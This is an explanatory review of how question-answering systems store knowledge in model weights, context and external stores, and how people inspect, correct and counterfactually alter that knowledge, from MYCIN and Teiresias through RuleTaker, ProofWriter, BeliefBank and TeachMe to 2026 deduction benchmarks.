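# Inspecting, correcting and counterfactually changing the knowledge behind question-answering systems

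## What a question-answering system relies on, and what it means to change it

A question-answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Programmers once wrote the facts and rules for these systems by hand. Most systems today are built around a language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. To explain an answer or correct a wrong one, people need to know where the fact behind it is stored.

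### Weights, context and store

The knowledge may be stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. A large model has billions of them. A model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state from its weights alone, without supporting text in the input. A model uses this knowledge when it is asked only for the capital of France and answers "Paris".

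Parametric knowledge is hard to find and change because a network, unlike a database, has no row where someone can look up and overwrite a fact such as the capital of France. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, described two methods that attempted to trace predictions to their origin. One looked for the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, and the other for the neurons (the network's small computing units) that mattered most to it. The two methods gave different explanations of the same predictions. Removing most of the neurons under study also had little effect on the predictions, although earlier work had assumed that these neurons held most of the model's knowledge.

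The system's other source of knowledge is the *context*, the text in the model's input alongside the question. If a user pastes in a museum's visitor page and asks about opening hours, the page is context. People can read and change this text, but the model uses it only for that question, whereas it uses the same weights for every user and question.

Designers therefore often keep a *store*, a collection of facts outside the weights, and fetch a few items from it for each question. Selecting those items is called *retrieval*. In a typical design, a search program scores the items by how closely they match the question and puts the best few into the context, and the model writes its answer using the question and the fetched text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Augenstein points out that both steps must succeed. The search may fetch the wrong items, or the model may fail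 to use the right item when it is in the context. The second failure is a particular worry in a *context-memory conflict*, where the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. For example, a model trained on old visitor pages may have learned one closing time while the context gives another.

### Inspecting, correcting and supposing otherwise

Take a store with two sentences in it:

- The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Fridays.
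- The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Sundays.

A visitor asks whether the museum is open at seven on Friday evening. Retrieval puts both sentences into the context, and the model answers no.

Inspecting the answer means finding what it depends on, which here should be the Friday sentence. A simple check is to change one sentence at a time and ask the question again. If a later Friday closing time changes the answer to yes, and a later Sunday closing time has no effect, the answer depended on the Friday sentence.

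A *correction* is a lasting change meant to make the system's knowledge true. Suppose the museum started staying open late on Fridays last month and nobody updated the store. A staff member changes "5 p.m." to "9 p.m." in the Friday sentence, and from then on the model should answer yes, whoever asks.

A *counterfactual premise* is a statement that the user knows to be false and supplies to see what would follow from it. For example, the user might ask on a Friday what the answer would be if it were Sunday. The answer goes back to no, because the museum closes at six on Sundays. The system should discard the premise afterwards. If it stored "today is Sunday" as a fact, it would wrongly answer no to the next visitor who asked about that Friday evening.

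Without the store, the hours are held only in the model's weights. There is no sentence to point to, so inspecting them becomes a research problem. Correcting them means retraining the model or using *weight editing*, which alters a trained model's parameters to change particular facts. A user can still type in the Sunday premise, but the Sunday hours must also come from the weights.

Correction matters more because models often guess when they don't know the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a November report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, found that when OpenAI's models did not know the answer to a factual question, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Astra guessed this often even though it had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

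### How to judge an answer or a change

*Entailment* is the relation between premises and a conclusion that follows from them. "The museum is open from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. on Fridays" entails "The museum is open at 7 p.m. on Fridays". It does not entail that the museum café is serving at seven, though many readers would assume so. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) point out in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that the standard task of natural language inference uses a looser notion, which accepts a conclusion if a person would typically draw it, even if it needs unstated background knowledge. Which notion is used determines what else should change when a sentence is corrected.

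Here, a model *believes* a statement if it answers and acts as though the statement were true. Suppose a model answers that a museum closes at nine on Fridays. If it also schedules the museum after an early dinner when asked to plan a Friday, it believes the museum is open late. If it schedules the visit for the morning, giving a five o'clock closing time as the reason, it does not believe this.

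A *faithful explanation* cites what the answer depended on. Suppose the model answers yes and quotes the Friday sentence, but would have answered yes without it because its training data already included the new hours. The quotation is accurate, but the explanation is unfaithful. A staff member who trusted it and edited the Friday sentence to change the answer would find that the answer stayed the same.

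There are four usual tests for changes to single facts. The examples below assume that someone has just changed the Friday closing time from five to nine.

| Test | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The change works as asked | "When does the museum close on Fridays?" now gets "nine" |
| Generality | It survives rewording | "How late can I look at the paintings on a Friday?" also gets "nine" |
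| Locality | Unrelated answers stay as they were | Sunday closing is still at six |
| Portability | It carries over to consequences | A two-hour visit that starts at half past six on Friday is now possible |

There is a trade-off between locality and portability. A method that spreads a change widely enough to update the Friday visit risks also changing the Sunday hours, which should stay the same. Augenstein lists unintended changes and the loss of rarely mentioned facts among the drawbacks of editing a model's knowledge.

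### Programs that people could tell things

The idea of improving a program by telling it facts is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behavior would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The program would hold a list of premises in a formal language, probably the predicate calculus (a standard notation of logic), draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that was a command. The person giving advice would need to know little or nothing about how the program worked.

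McCarthy preferred statements to commands for reasons that still apply to present systems. Statements have logical consequences, so a program can draw several conclusions from one. Their order matters less, so it is easy to add more later. The instructor also needs to know less about the program's current state. McCarthy acknowledged that commands run faster.

The same paper contains an early complaint about storing knowledge as numbers. Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position, and McCarthy saw no way for such a scheme to arrive at an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy also argued that small but interesting changes in behavior have no simple representation in a "nerve net". Changing a museum's closing time inside a language model poses much the same difficulty.

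The Advice Taker was only a proposal, but in the 1970s researchers built expert systems, which held a specialist's know-how as if-then rules. Some of these could answer questions about their own conclusions. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how this worked in MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. In a sample session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to use, along with the conditions it has already established, which are the organism's Gram stain, shape and use of oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal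 that this one serves. Typing HOW displays how MYCIN established an earlier fact. For the organism's use of oxygen, it prints the rule it used, and for the Gram stain, which the doctor had entered, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of its goals, the rules it tried for each and the reason any rule failed. Its explanations reported the steps that had actually produced the conclusion, so they were faithful in the sense given above. The method is still taught. *Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds a "whynot" question for conclusions the system failed to reach, and recommends using the same questions to explain answers and to debug the knowledge behind them. However, MYCIN could cite a rule but could not justify it. According to *Extensions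 to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, WHY meant only which rule contained the current goal and what that rule would conclude.

In the program Teiresias, inspection led to correction. Davis (1977), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, presented it as a way for experts to add rules without a programmer. A longer paper with the same title (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session. MYCIN has named two likely organisms, and the expert objects that one is wrong and that two others are missing. Teiresias shows the rule behind the wrong one. The expert accepts the rule but says that one of its conditions, that the organism's family is unknown, should have failed. Teiresias then displays two rules that might have supplied the family and marks the condition that failed in each. Both rules are sound, so a rule must be missing, and the expert types one in.

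Teiresias also compared the new rule with similar ones. Most of them mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so the program offered to add such a condition. It then asked for the reason for the change, a step Davis included because old rules that seemed to make little sense had sometimes astonished MYCIN's experts. When Teiresias reran the case, all three errors were gone with no further work from the expert. Once the organism's family was established, the rule behind the wrong organism no longer applied, and another rule, which had failed before, supplied the two missing organisms.

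The demonstration is weak evidence of how well practising doctors would have done. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, Davis is listed in the program's log as the author of the repair, and the rerun covered a single patient.

Even this session shows some of the difficulty of writing knowledge formally. The expert typed two short conditions in English, Teiresias parsed them as four, and the expert had to reword and delete until two correct ones remained. Internally, "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg" had to become `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. The builders of Cyc, a very large collection of general knowledge, had the same problem on a larger scale. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) recounts that they began with a simple notation and found over the first several years that they needed a formal language as expressive as English. They identified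 each useful axiom individually, wrote it in logic, and checked by hand that it was correct, general enough and in the right place. In the early 2000s, three teams encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook for Project Halo, an attempt to build a program that could pass science exams. This cost on the order of $10,000 a page, and specialists also had to translate the exam questions into logic before the programs could answer them.

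Clark and colleagues call formal representation a major obstacle to the Advice Taker's goal. In 2020, they could cite few systems that reliably and automatically translated several sentences of text into a formal theory, a set of facts and rules from which answers follow. They proposed leaving the facts and rules in English and training a neural network to draw the conclusions.

### Four views and five points of dispute

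That proposal is one of four views on where a system's facts should be stored and how people should change them. Clark and colleagues would have people write the knowledge as sentences for the model to reason over. A rival approach starts from the beliefs a model already has and lets users add corrections in plain language. Advocates of weight editing would change the fact inside the network, so that no correction has to be supplied with the question. Other researchers would train models from the start to look facts up, hoping that fewer facts end up in the weights.

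These views differ on five points. The first is whether answers depend on the sentences shown to the model. If they don't, editing the store doesn't control the answers, and the museum's staff can rewrite the Friday hours without effect. The second is whether a model follows a sentence that contradicts its training, as corrections often do. The third is whether it can reason from a premise it would otherwise treat as false, and then drop that premise, as counterfactual changes require. The fourth is how far one change spreads and how far it should. The fifth is how to maintain the store, a problem for every view that relies on one. The two sentences about the museum may become a million sentences written by many people, some of which give conflicting Friday hours.

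## The case for knowledge written as sentences the model reasons over

Clark and colleagues tested their proposal by training language models, which they named RuleTakers, to judge whether a statement follows from a short list of facts and rules in English. Each list described a different made-up world, so remembering facts from earlier problems would not help. The model would have to work from the sentences in its context, which anyone could read and change.

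### Making the problems

A program generated the problems by first building small theories in formal logic, each with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules chosen at random. Some theories were about people and their attributes, and others were about animals that chase, eat or like one another. The program then applied each theory's rules until they yielded nothing new, a procedure called forward inference. This produced every conclusion of the theory, with the proof of each. Finally, the program chose statements to ask about and turned everything into English with simple templates.

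Here is part of one theory, slightly reworded:

- Bob is big.
- Bob is round.
- Big people are rough.
- Anyone young and round is kind.
- Anyone round and big is blue.
- Rough people are green.

The statement "Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, which makes him rough, and being rough makes him green. This chain has two steps, so the question has a depth of 2. At depth 0, the statement is already in the theory and the model only has to find it. Forward inference also makes Bob blue, since he is both round and big, but the answer doesn't depend on that.

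The correct answer to "Is Bob kind?" is false. The only rule about kindness requires someone young and round, nothing in the theory makes Bob young, and RuleTaker uses the *closed-world assumption*, which counts anything the theory neither states nor implies as false. This assumption suits a complete list. If a museum lists all its late openings and Tuesday is missing, the museum does not open late on Tuesdays. If the list is incomplete, the right answer for Tuesday is "unknown".

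*Negation as failure* applies the same idea inside a rule. A condition containing "not" holds whenever what it denies cannot be proved from the theory. Under one of the hand-written rules that Clark and colleagues used later, a circuit is complete if it does not have a switch. When no sentence mentions a switch, the rule applies. If someone then adds that the circuit has a switch, the rule no longer applies, and the circuit is complete only if the switch is on. Correcting a store by adding a sentence can therefore remove old conclusions as well as add new ones.

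The program made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Half the answers were true and half false, so guessing would score 50%. No theory appeared in both the training and the test data.

### How well it worked

Clark and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each of five datasets. Every copy scored at least 99% on new problems of the kind it had trained on. The researchers then tested all five copies on the deepest test set.

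| Deepest training problems | Accuracy at depth 0 | At depth 3 | At depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (lookup only) | 100% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Depth 1 | 100% | 23.1% | 12.3% |
| Depth 2 | 100% | 71.1% | 37.2% |
| Depth 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Depth 5 | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Some of these scores are far below chance because the lookup-only copy had learned to call a statement false unless it was written in the context, and most of the deep questions were about true statements. The copy trained to depth 3 scored 97.6% on five-step questions, although it had never trained on a question that needed more than three steps. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can learn a general procedure from such data, though Clark and colleagues left open whether to call it reasoning. They also checked whether removing a sentence changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues later argued that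 models can score this well by exploiting statistical patterns in the problems.

The next tests used six sets of rules written by people. Two were versions, worded by Clark and colleagues, of a well-known logic puzzle about birds that can fly unless they are abnormal in some way. The other four described electrical circuits. The RuleTakers had not trained on any of these sets, and nearly all the vocabulary was new. The copy trained to depth 5 scored above 90% on five of the six. On the last and most complex, Electricity4, it scored 76.7%, while the copy trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%.

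Almost all the failures on Electricity4 involved rules whose condition begins with one thing and whose conclusion is about another. In the rule that a bell rings if a current runs through it, for example, the condition begins with the current but the conclusion is about the bell. The generator had rarely produced such rules, and the model often called the conclusion true when the condition had not been met. A person writing one would have had no warning that the model handled it badly.

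Clark and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to reword the synthetic sentences. For example, "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold". The best model not trained on reworded sentences scored 66.6% overall and about 25% on four-step questions. A model trained on other reworded theories scored 98.8%. So in 2020 the method could handle more natural English, but only after training on thousands of examples.

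### Explaining, correcting and supposing

Clark and colleagues expected written knowledge to make answers easier to explain, because people could ask which sentences an answer needed. The answer that Bob is green, for example, needs one fact and two rules. The group also expected that users could correct a wrong answer by adding the missing sentence or fixing the false one in ordinary English, and that the system could use the corrected knowledge for later problems too. Members of the group later built TeachMe, a system based on users' corrections.

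The third promise was counterfactual reasoning, which they demonstrated with nails. One context stated that metals conduct electricity, that insulators do not, that plastic is an insulator and that nails are plastic. The model answered that a nail does not conduct electricity. When they replaced the statement that plastic is an insulator with "Plastic is a metal", the model answered that a nail does conduct. In a second pair of contexts, turning metal nails into insulators changed the answer from true to false.

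Clark and colleagues called this example anecdotal. It consists of four short contexts. In each altered context, the false sentence replaced the true one, so the context never contradicted itself. If a user had added "Plastic is a metal" without removing the old sentence, the context would have implied both that nails conduct and that they don't. Clark and colleagues had not tested the model on inconsistent theories.

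They attributed the result to the model reasoning with the knowledge in its context instead of the fixed knowledge it picked up in pretraining, its earlier training on general text. The design of the training data makes this plausible. Bob is kind in one theory and unkind in the next, so memorizing facts about him is useless, but the way to combine facts and rules stays the same.

Pretraining still helped, probably because it had taught the model English. Clark and colleagues made a version of the depth-3 data in which they systematically swapped every word for a random one, so the sentences had no grammar. A model trained on this version scored 83.3%, compared with 99.3% on the original.

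### Strict and tolerant reasoning

These theories were tiny, with fewer than 20 facts and 10 rules. The model could read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a larger body of knowledge would need retrieval. Each rule could refer to only one unnamed person or thing, which excluded the rule that your father's father is your grandfather because it involves three people.

Clark and colleagues also had not trained the model on statements such as "A country has exactly one capital". Without that statement, a correction that names a country's new capital does not imply that the old city is no longer the capital.

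"Most birds fly" is also difficult because its formal meaning is unclear, so a generator has no agreed way to label which conclusions follow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out patterns of inference for statements of this kind. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, until someone adds that Tweety doesn't. An exception for one object also shouldn't block the conclusion for others. If heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A may be an exception, it is still reasonable to conclude that B is on the table.

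The deepest problem is that Clark and colleagues wanted conclusions that the sentences justify but also a model that tolerates loose wording and obvious gaps, and these aims conflict. RuleTaker was sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. One reworded theory mentioned Charlie's green teeth, and the model was supposed to conclude that Charlie was green, which does not strictly follow. Yet given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, the model would conclude that the car was not working, because it could not prove that the car had gas.

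In one example, a model is given the statement that buildings have roofs. They would prefer it to accept that a house has a roof even if nobody has written that houses are buildings, but not if someone has written that houses are *not* buildings. They did not know how to decide in general which gaps a model may fill.

With a strict model, the people who maintain the store have to write down every link in the reasoning, however trivial. A tolerant model fills the gaps from its parametric knowledge, so the stored sentences no longer account for the whole answer, and correcting them may not change it.

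### From answers to proofs

RuleTaker could only answer true or false. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a larger model to also write a proof. They compared two methods. In the first, the model wrote the answer and the whole proof at once. In the second, it drew a one-step conclusion, added it to the context and repeated this until nothing new followed. For Bob, it would write "Bob is rough", add that sentence to the context, and then derive "Bob is green" from it.

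Both methods worked well on proofs no longer than those in training. But when Tafjord and colleagues trained them on theories with questions up to depth 3 and tested them at depth 5, the step-by-step method got 87.8% of the proofs exactly right and the all-at-once method got 27.4%. The step-by-step model also scored 97.1% on Electricity4, the set of rules on which RuleTaker had done poorly.

A proof written all at once may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The step-by-step method looks for the answer among conclusions the model has already drawn, so the answer depends on the steps before it. Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs faithful for that reason. There is less guarantee that each individual step is faithful, because the model writes a conclusion and the list of sentences behind it together, and it could cite the wrong ones. The method is also slow, since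 it derives everything it can before looking for the answer.

ProofWriter also added two features that help with correction. One version dropped the closed-world assumption and could answer "unknown". Another took a statement that the theory could not prove and listed the single facts that would each make it provable, which could show a user what to add. In one example, the theory could not prove that Dave was rough, and the model listed "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart", either of which would be enough. The model found exactly the right set of missing facts for about 94% of the synthetic questions.

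Tafjord and colleagues also repaired RuleTaker's data. A bug had let in a few theories whose rules allowed more than one valid set of answers, so some of the original questions may have had no single right answer.

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) judged each proof step by the notion of entailment used in natural language inference, which is looser than ProofWriter's strict deduction. Trained annotators spent about 600 hours building the dataset, EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 proofs for answers to school science questions. Each proof is a tree that combines known facts into intermediate conclusions and ends at the answer. One answer is that mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide because this helps them find food, and its proof needs the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. A model left that fact out of its tree, and a reader who checked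 the tree could see that it was missing.

The models found these trees much harder to write than RuleTaker-style proofs. When the context held only the sentences the tree needed, 35.3% of the trees were entirely correct, and this fell to 25.6% when irrelevant sentences were mixed in. When the system had to find the sentences in a large collection, only 2.9% were correct, partly because retrieval found only about two thirds of the sentences. The automatic scoring was harsh, since human judges accepted 58% of the trees in a sample from the easiest task. The errors still show the drawback of tolerating looser inference, because nearly half of the invalid steps relied on knowledge that was elsewhere in the context but not among the sentences the step cited.

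Writing down enough facts by hand is slow, so in *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 for facts that supported the answers to a set of science questions. This gave 20,561 sentences, and removing repeats and sentences that others already implied left 8,722. From these they selected short lists, in one method by choosing the facts that proofs used most often. Using such a list alongside Wikipedia let their system trace up to 8% more answers fully back to written sentences. People can inspect the list, but its sentences come from GPT-4's parametric knowledge and may repeat its mistakes.

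### Deduction from stated rules in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are out of date. Current general-purpose models solve short deductions almost perfectly without special training, and researchers have moved on to much longer ones. For example, *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 seemed to fall to chance on problems that required looking 300 or more steps ahead.

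Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight models on chains of up to 22 steps. They wrote the problems in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that background knowledge and ambiguous English would not interfere. All eight did almost perfectly on shallow problems, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. The test did not include the newer GPT-6 models.

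Deeper problems were also longer, since each proof used every fact and rule in the context. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same contexts, which had a median length of about 2,600 tokens. Accuracy fell from 85.5% on lookups to 68.3% on ten-step questions, so depth lowered accuracy even when length stayed the same. Length also lowered accuracy, since the same models scored 99.1% on lookups in very short contexts.

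The explanations were less reliable than the answers. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries named the missing fact. The other summaries would have been no help to someone repairing the theory, or would have led them to look in the wrong place.

Models also differ in how well they follow instructions about missing information. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record showing that some software passed its tests but not mentioning approval for release. The software is unapproved if the record of approvals is complete, but its status is unknown if the record may be incomplete. The study kept the facts and rules the same and changed only the instruction about which records were complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all questions correctly, but in scenarios where the instruction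 could change the answer, it got every version right only 77.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% for Llama 4 Maverick and 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek tended to answer "unknown" when the instruction made the answer "false". The study did not cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The word "not" causes further trouble when rules form a loop. Suppose that Ann is on duty if Bob is not, and Bob is on duty if Ann is not. Either could be on duty. Logicians differ on how to answer whether Ann is: yes, if it is enough that she is on duty in one consistent account; no, if she must be on duty in all of them; or undefined. RuleTaker was meant to exclude such loops. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) includes them and tells each model which reading to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly, while three smaller open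 models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

Real rules are harder to apply than these puzzles. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has 240 tasks built from tax rules, security standards, game rules and other documents, with the facts of each case spread over several files. Correct answers lose points for weak reasoning. Even with the correct rules supplied, the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 60.4 out of 100, and it scored 55.3 when it also had to find the rules. In that second setting, the average score across 11 models fell from 76.5 on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. In one game task, Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule that a protective ward works only once, but still treated the ward as active after its first use and answered incorrectly.

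Rules with nested exceptions have caused errors too. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 cases about a fictional spacecraft law, and failed them again in all 70 repeat attempts. By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The answers drawn from a store of rules can therefore change even when nobody has edited the rules.

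Aethis, the company Simpson and colleagues work for, offers an alternative. A language model translates the written rules into formal ones, and a conventional solver applies them, giving the same answer every time. Bao and colleagues also found that translating the rules for a solver helped models follow the interpretation they had been told to use. Such translation weakens one of the original reasons for having a neural network do the deduction, which was that text is hard to translate into logic. The store can stay in English for people to read and edit while a solver draws the conclusions, but someone has to check that each formal rule still means the same as the English sentence.

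## The case for letting users correct a model's own beliefs in plain language

A language model already picks up in training much of the knowledge that people would have to write down for a system like RuleTaker. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, including some of the RuleTaker group, therefore tried having the model supply most of the knowledge and show which of its beliefs led to each answer. When one of those beliefs is wrong, the user corrects it in an ordinary sentence, and the system keeps the sentence for later questions.

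### Combining a stated rule with an unstated belief

The approach depends on whether a model can combine a sentence it has just read with something it learned in training. Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020), in *Leap-Of-Thought*, trained RoBERTa to do this. In their main example, the model wrongly answers that a whale doesn't have a belly button. Given the rule "A mammal has a belly button", it answers correctly, although the context doesn't include the fact that a whale is a mammal.

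The researchers made about 31,000 training examples from databases of everyday facts. Each had a statement to judge, and most also had a rule that settled it and some distracting sentences. In half the examples, they removed the linking sentence, such as "A whale is a mammal". When trained without this step, the model called a statement false whenever the link was missing from the context.

On new examples, the model scored 65.2% without the rule, 88.8% with the rule, and 99.7% with both the rule and the link. To find out why the rule alone was not always enough, the researchers asked the model about the missing links separately. The model scored 99.7% on the original questions when it had all the relevant links right, and 13.0% when it had them all wrong. It was wrong about 17% of the links, and adding the correct versions of these to the context raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.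 So most of the errors came from wrong beliefs that a user could have fixed with a sentence or two.

The model might already have leaned towards the right answers, so the researchers repeated the test with invented properties such as "A toucan is a group-1". Adding the correct links raised accuracy from 76.9% to 94.1%.

The model also accepted false statements. In one test, the context stated that the Beatles have four members and then named four, including false ones such as Mick Jagger. The model still concluded that nobody else could be a member. Talmor and colleagues warned that users could spread misinformation by teaching such a system false facts, and that someone would have to monitor what they taught it.

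### Keeping a model's answers consistent

A belief that changes from one question to the next is hard to correct. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model answered that oxygen is colorless and then that it is blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, and then that the gas plants produce is green.

BeliefBank leaves the model unchanged and stores its yes-or-no answers as sentences, each with the model's confidence. A program called a constraint solver compares these answers with a list of 2,612 constraints, such as "a dog has a tail" or "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Reversing an answer adds a penalty that grows with the model's confidence in it, and violating a constraint adds one that grows with the constraint's strength. The solver chooses the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. For example, the model had answered that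 a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with its answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

BeliefBank also adds the model's earlier answers to the context of new questions. The model answered that a swallow has gills, but when the context included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, it answered that a swallow has no gills.

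The researchers tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants, most of them false. To keep the false statements from dominating the results, they used the F1 score, which falls both when a system accepts false statements and when it rejects true ones. The model alone accepted far too many statements, including that a poodle is a bathroom. F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8 with the solver alone and to 86.6 with both methods. Consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied, rose from 72.5% to 96.0% with the solver alone.

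Greater consistency sometimes made an answer worse. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because rats have tails and catch mice, both weak evidence of being a cat. Early mistakes in the context also led to later ones. After wrongly answering that a poodle is not a mammal, the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

In a brief test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. F1 and consistency each ended 2 points higher, not counting the gain from the corrected beliefs themselves.

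People had to select and check BeliefBank's constraints by hand. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed that work with REFLEX, a system in which the model generates its own supporting statements and rules, forming a network with more than 350 nodes for an average question. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but accuracy barely changed. In one case, the model assigned high confidence to two false beliefs, that river deltas are water reservoirs and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. These beliefs are consistent with each other, and the solver concluded that river deltas could always provide fresh water. A solver cannot detect errors like this from the model's beliefs alone, so the correction has to come from outside.

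### Showing the belief behind an answer

Users have to find a belief before they can correct it. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) writes proofs like those in EntailmentBank but takes the premises from the model's own knowledge. It works backwards from a possible answer. For "A suit of armor conducts electricity", it generates the premises that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

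The same model then scores each premise from 0 to 1 for whether it is true, and scores the inference for whether the conclusion follows. The proof's score is the product of these scores. If the premises score 0.9 and 0.8 and the inference 0.95, the proof scores about 0.68. Entailer keeps a proof only if its score is higher than the model's direct confidence in the conclusion. In the armor example, the model's confidence was high for both premises but not for the conclusion. Entailer can look for support for the premises in the same way, up to three levels deep.

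Here a model believes a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true, which is an easier test to pass than one that also requires the model to act on the statement. Tafjord and colleagues call a proof truthful if the model believes everything in it, so a truthful proof can still contain false statements. They call the proof faithful because their system, Entailer, always chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof, but the proof doesn't explain how the network arrived at the scores.

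Entailer answered 75.2% of questions correctly on OBQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, the same as when the model answered directly. On QuaRTz, a multiple-choice test of how one quantity affects another, it answered 75.4% correctly, compared with 74.1% for direct answers. Human judges looked at 100 explanations of correct answers and found that the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70% of them, compared with 34% for Macaw, an earlier system that wrote explanations without checking them.

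Many wrong answers had causes other than a false belief. On 51 OBQA questions, Entailer was wrong although the direct answer was right. False beliefs caused a third of these errors, bad reasoning caused 47%, and faulty questions caused the rest. One proof concluded that new leaves begin to grow in the fall because old leaves fall then and "new leaves begin to grow". Entailer was also slow, taking about six minutes per four-choice question.

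### How TeachMe uses a correction

Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, added a memory of users' corrections to Entailer and called the result TeachMe. Their main example is whether a magnet can attract a penny.

TeachMe first turns the possible answers into hypotheses: "A magnet can attract a penny" and "A magnet cannot attract a penny". It generates premises to prove each one and asks the model whether each premise is true. It discards any proof with a premise to which the model answers no, then scores the remaining proofs and shows the user the best one with its answer.

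TeachMe first answered that a magnet can attract a penny, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user typed the correction "A penny is made of copper". TeachMe tried again with this sentence as its first premise, but added another false belief, that a magnet can attract copper, and reached the same wrong answer. The user marked the new premise as false, and TeachMe stored its opposite, "A magnet cannot attract copper". On the third attempt, it answered correctly and gave the two corrections as its reasons.

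Users can also tell TeachMe that a statement it rejected is true, choose a premise from the facts it considered, or block an inference that doesn't follow from its premises.

The corrections stay in the memory. For each later question, a standard search method called BM25 retrieves up to five sentences from it, ranked by the words they share with the question, with rare words weighted more heavily. TeachMe adds these sentences to the model's context, where they can affect both the premises the model generates and the scores. TeachMe also makes the model generate one proof starting from each retrieved sentence and one with no fixed start, so five sentences give six proofs for each possible answer.

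When the user later asked whether a magnet can attract a copper pan, the search fetched "A magnet cannot attract copper". The model supplied the other premise, that a copper pan is made of copper, and TeachMe answered correctly without any change to the model's weights.

The user's sentence about pennies was not quite right either. American pennies made since 1982 are mostly zinc with a thin copper coating, and magnets attract British pennies made since 1992 because they have a steel core. TeachMe checks a user's sentence only by asking the model whether it is true.

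### How much the corrections helped

In the larger experiment, a program simulated the user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program took the main fact behind the right answer from the dataset and stored it. TeachMe then answered the test questions with no further corrections.

| Test questions | Model answering directly | TeachMe before corrections | TeachMe after corrections |
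|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (500) | 75.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| QuaRTz (557) | 74.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% |

These scores were within about a point of what TeachMe achieved when its memory held the facts for every training question, although the program had corrected it on fewer than a third of those questions. The improvement over the model's direct answers was smaller, at 1.8 points on each set, because answering through proofs had initially lowered accuracy. The simulated user was also unusually helpful because it always had the right fact to supply.

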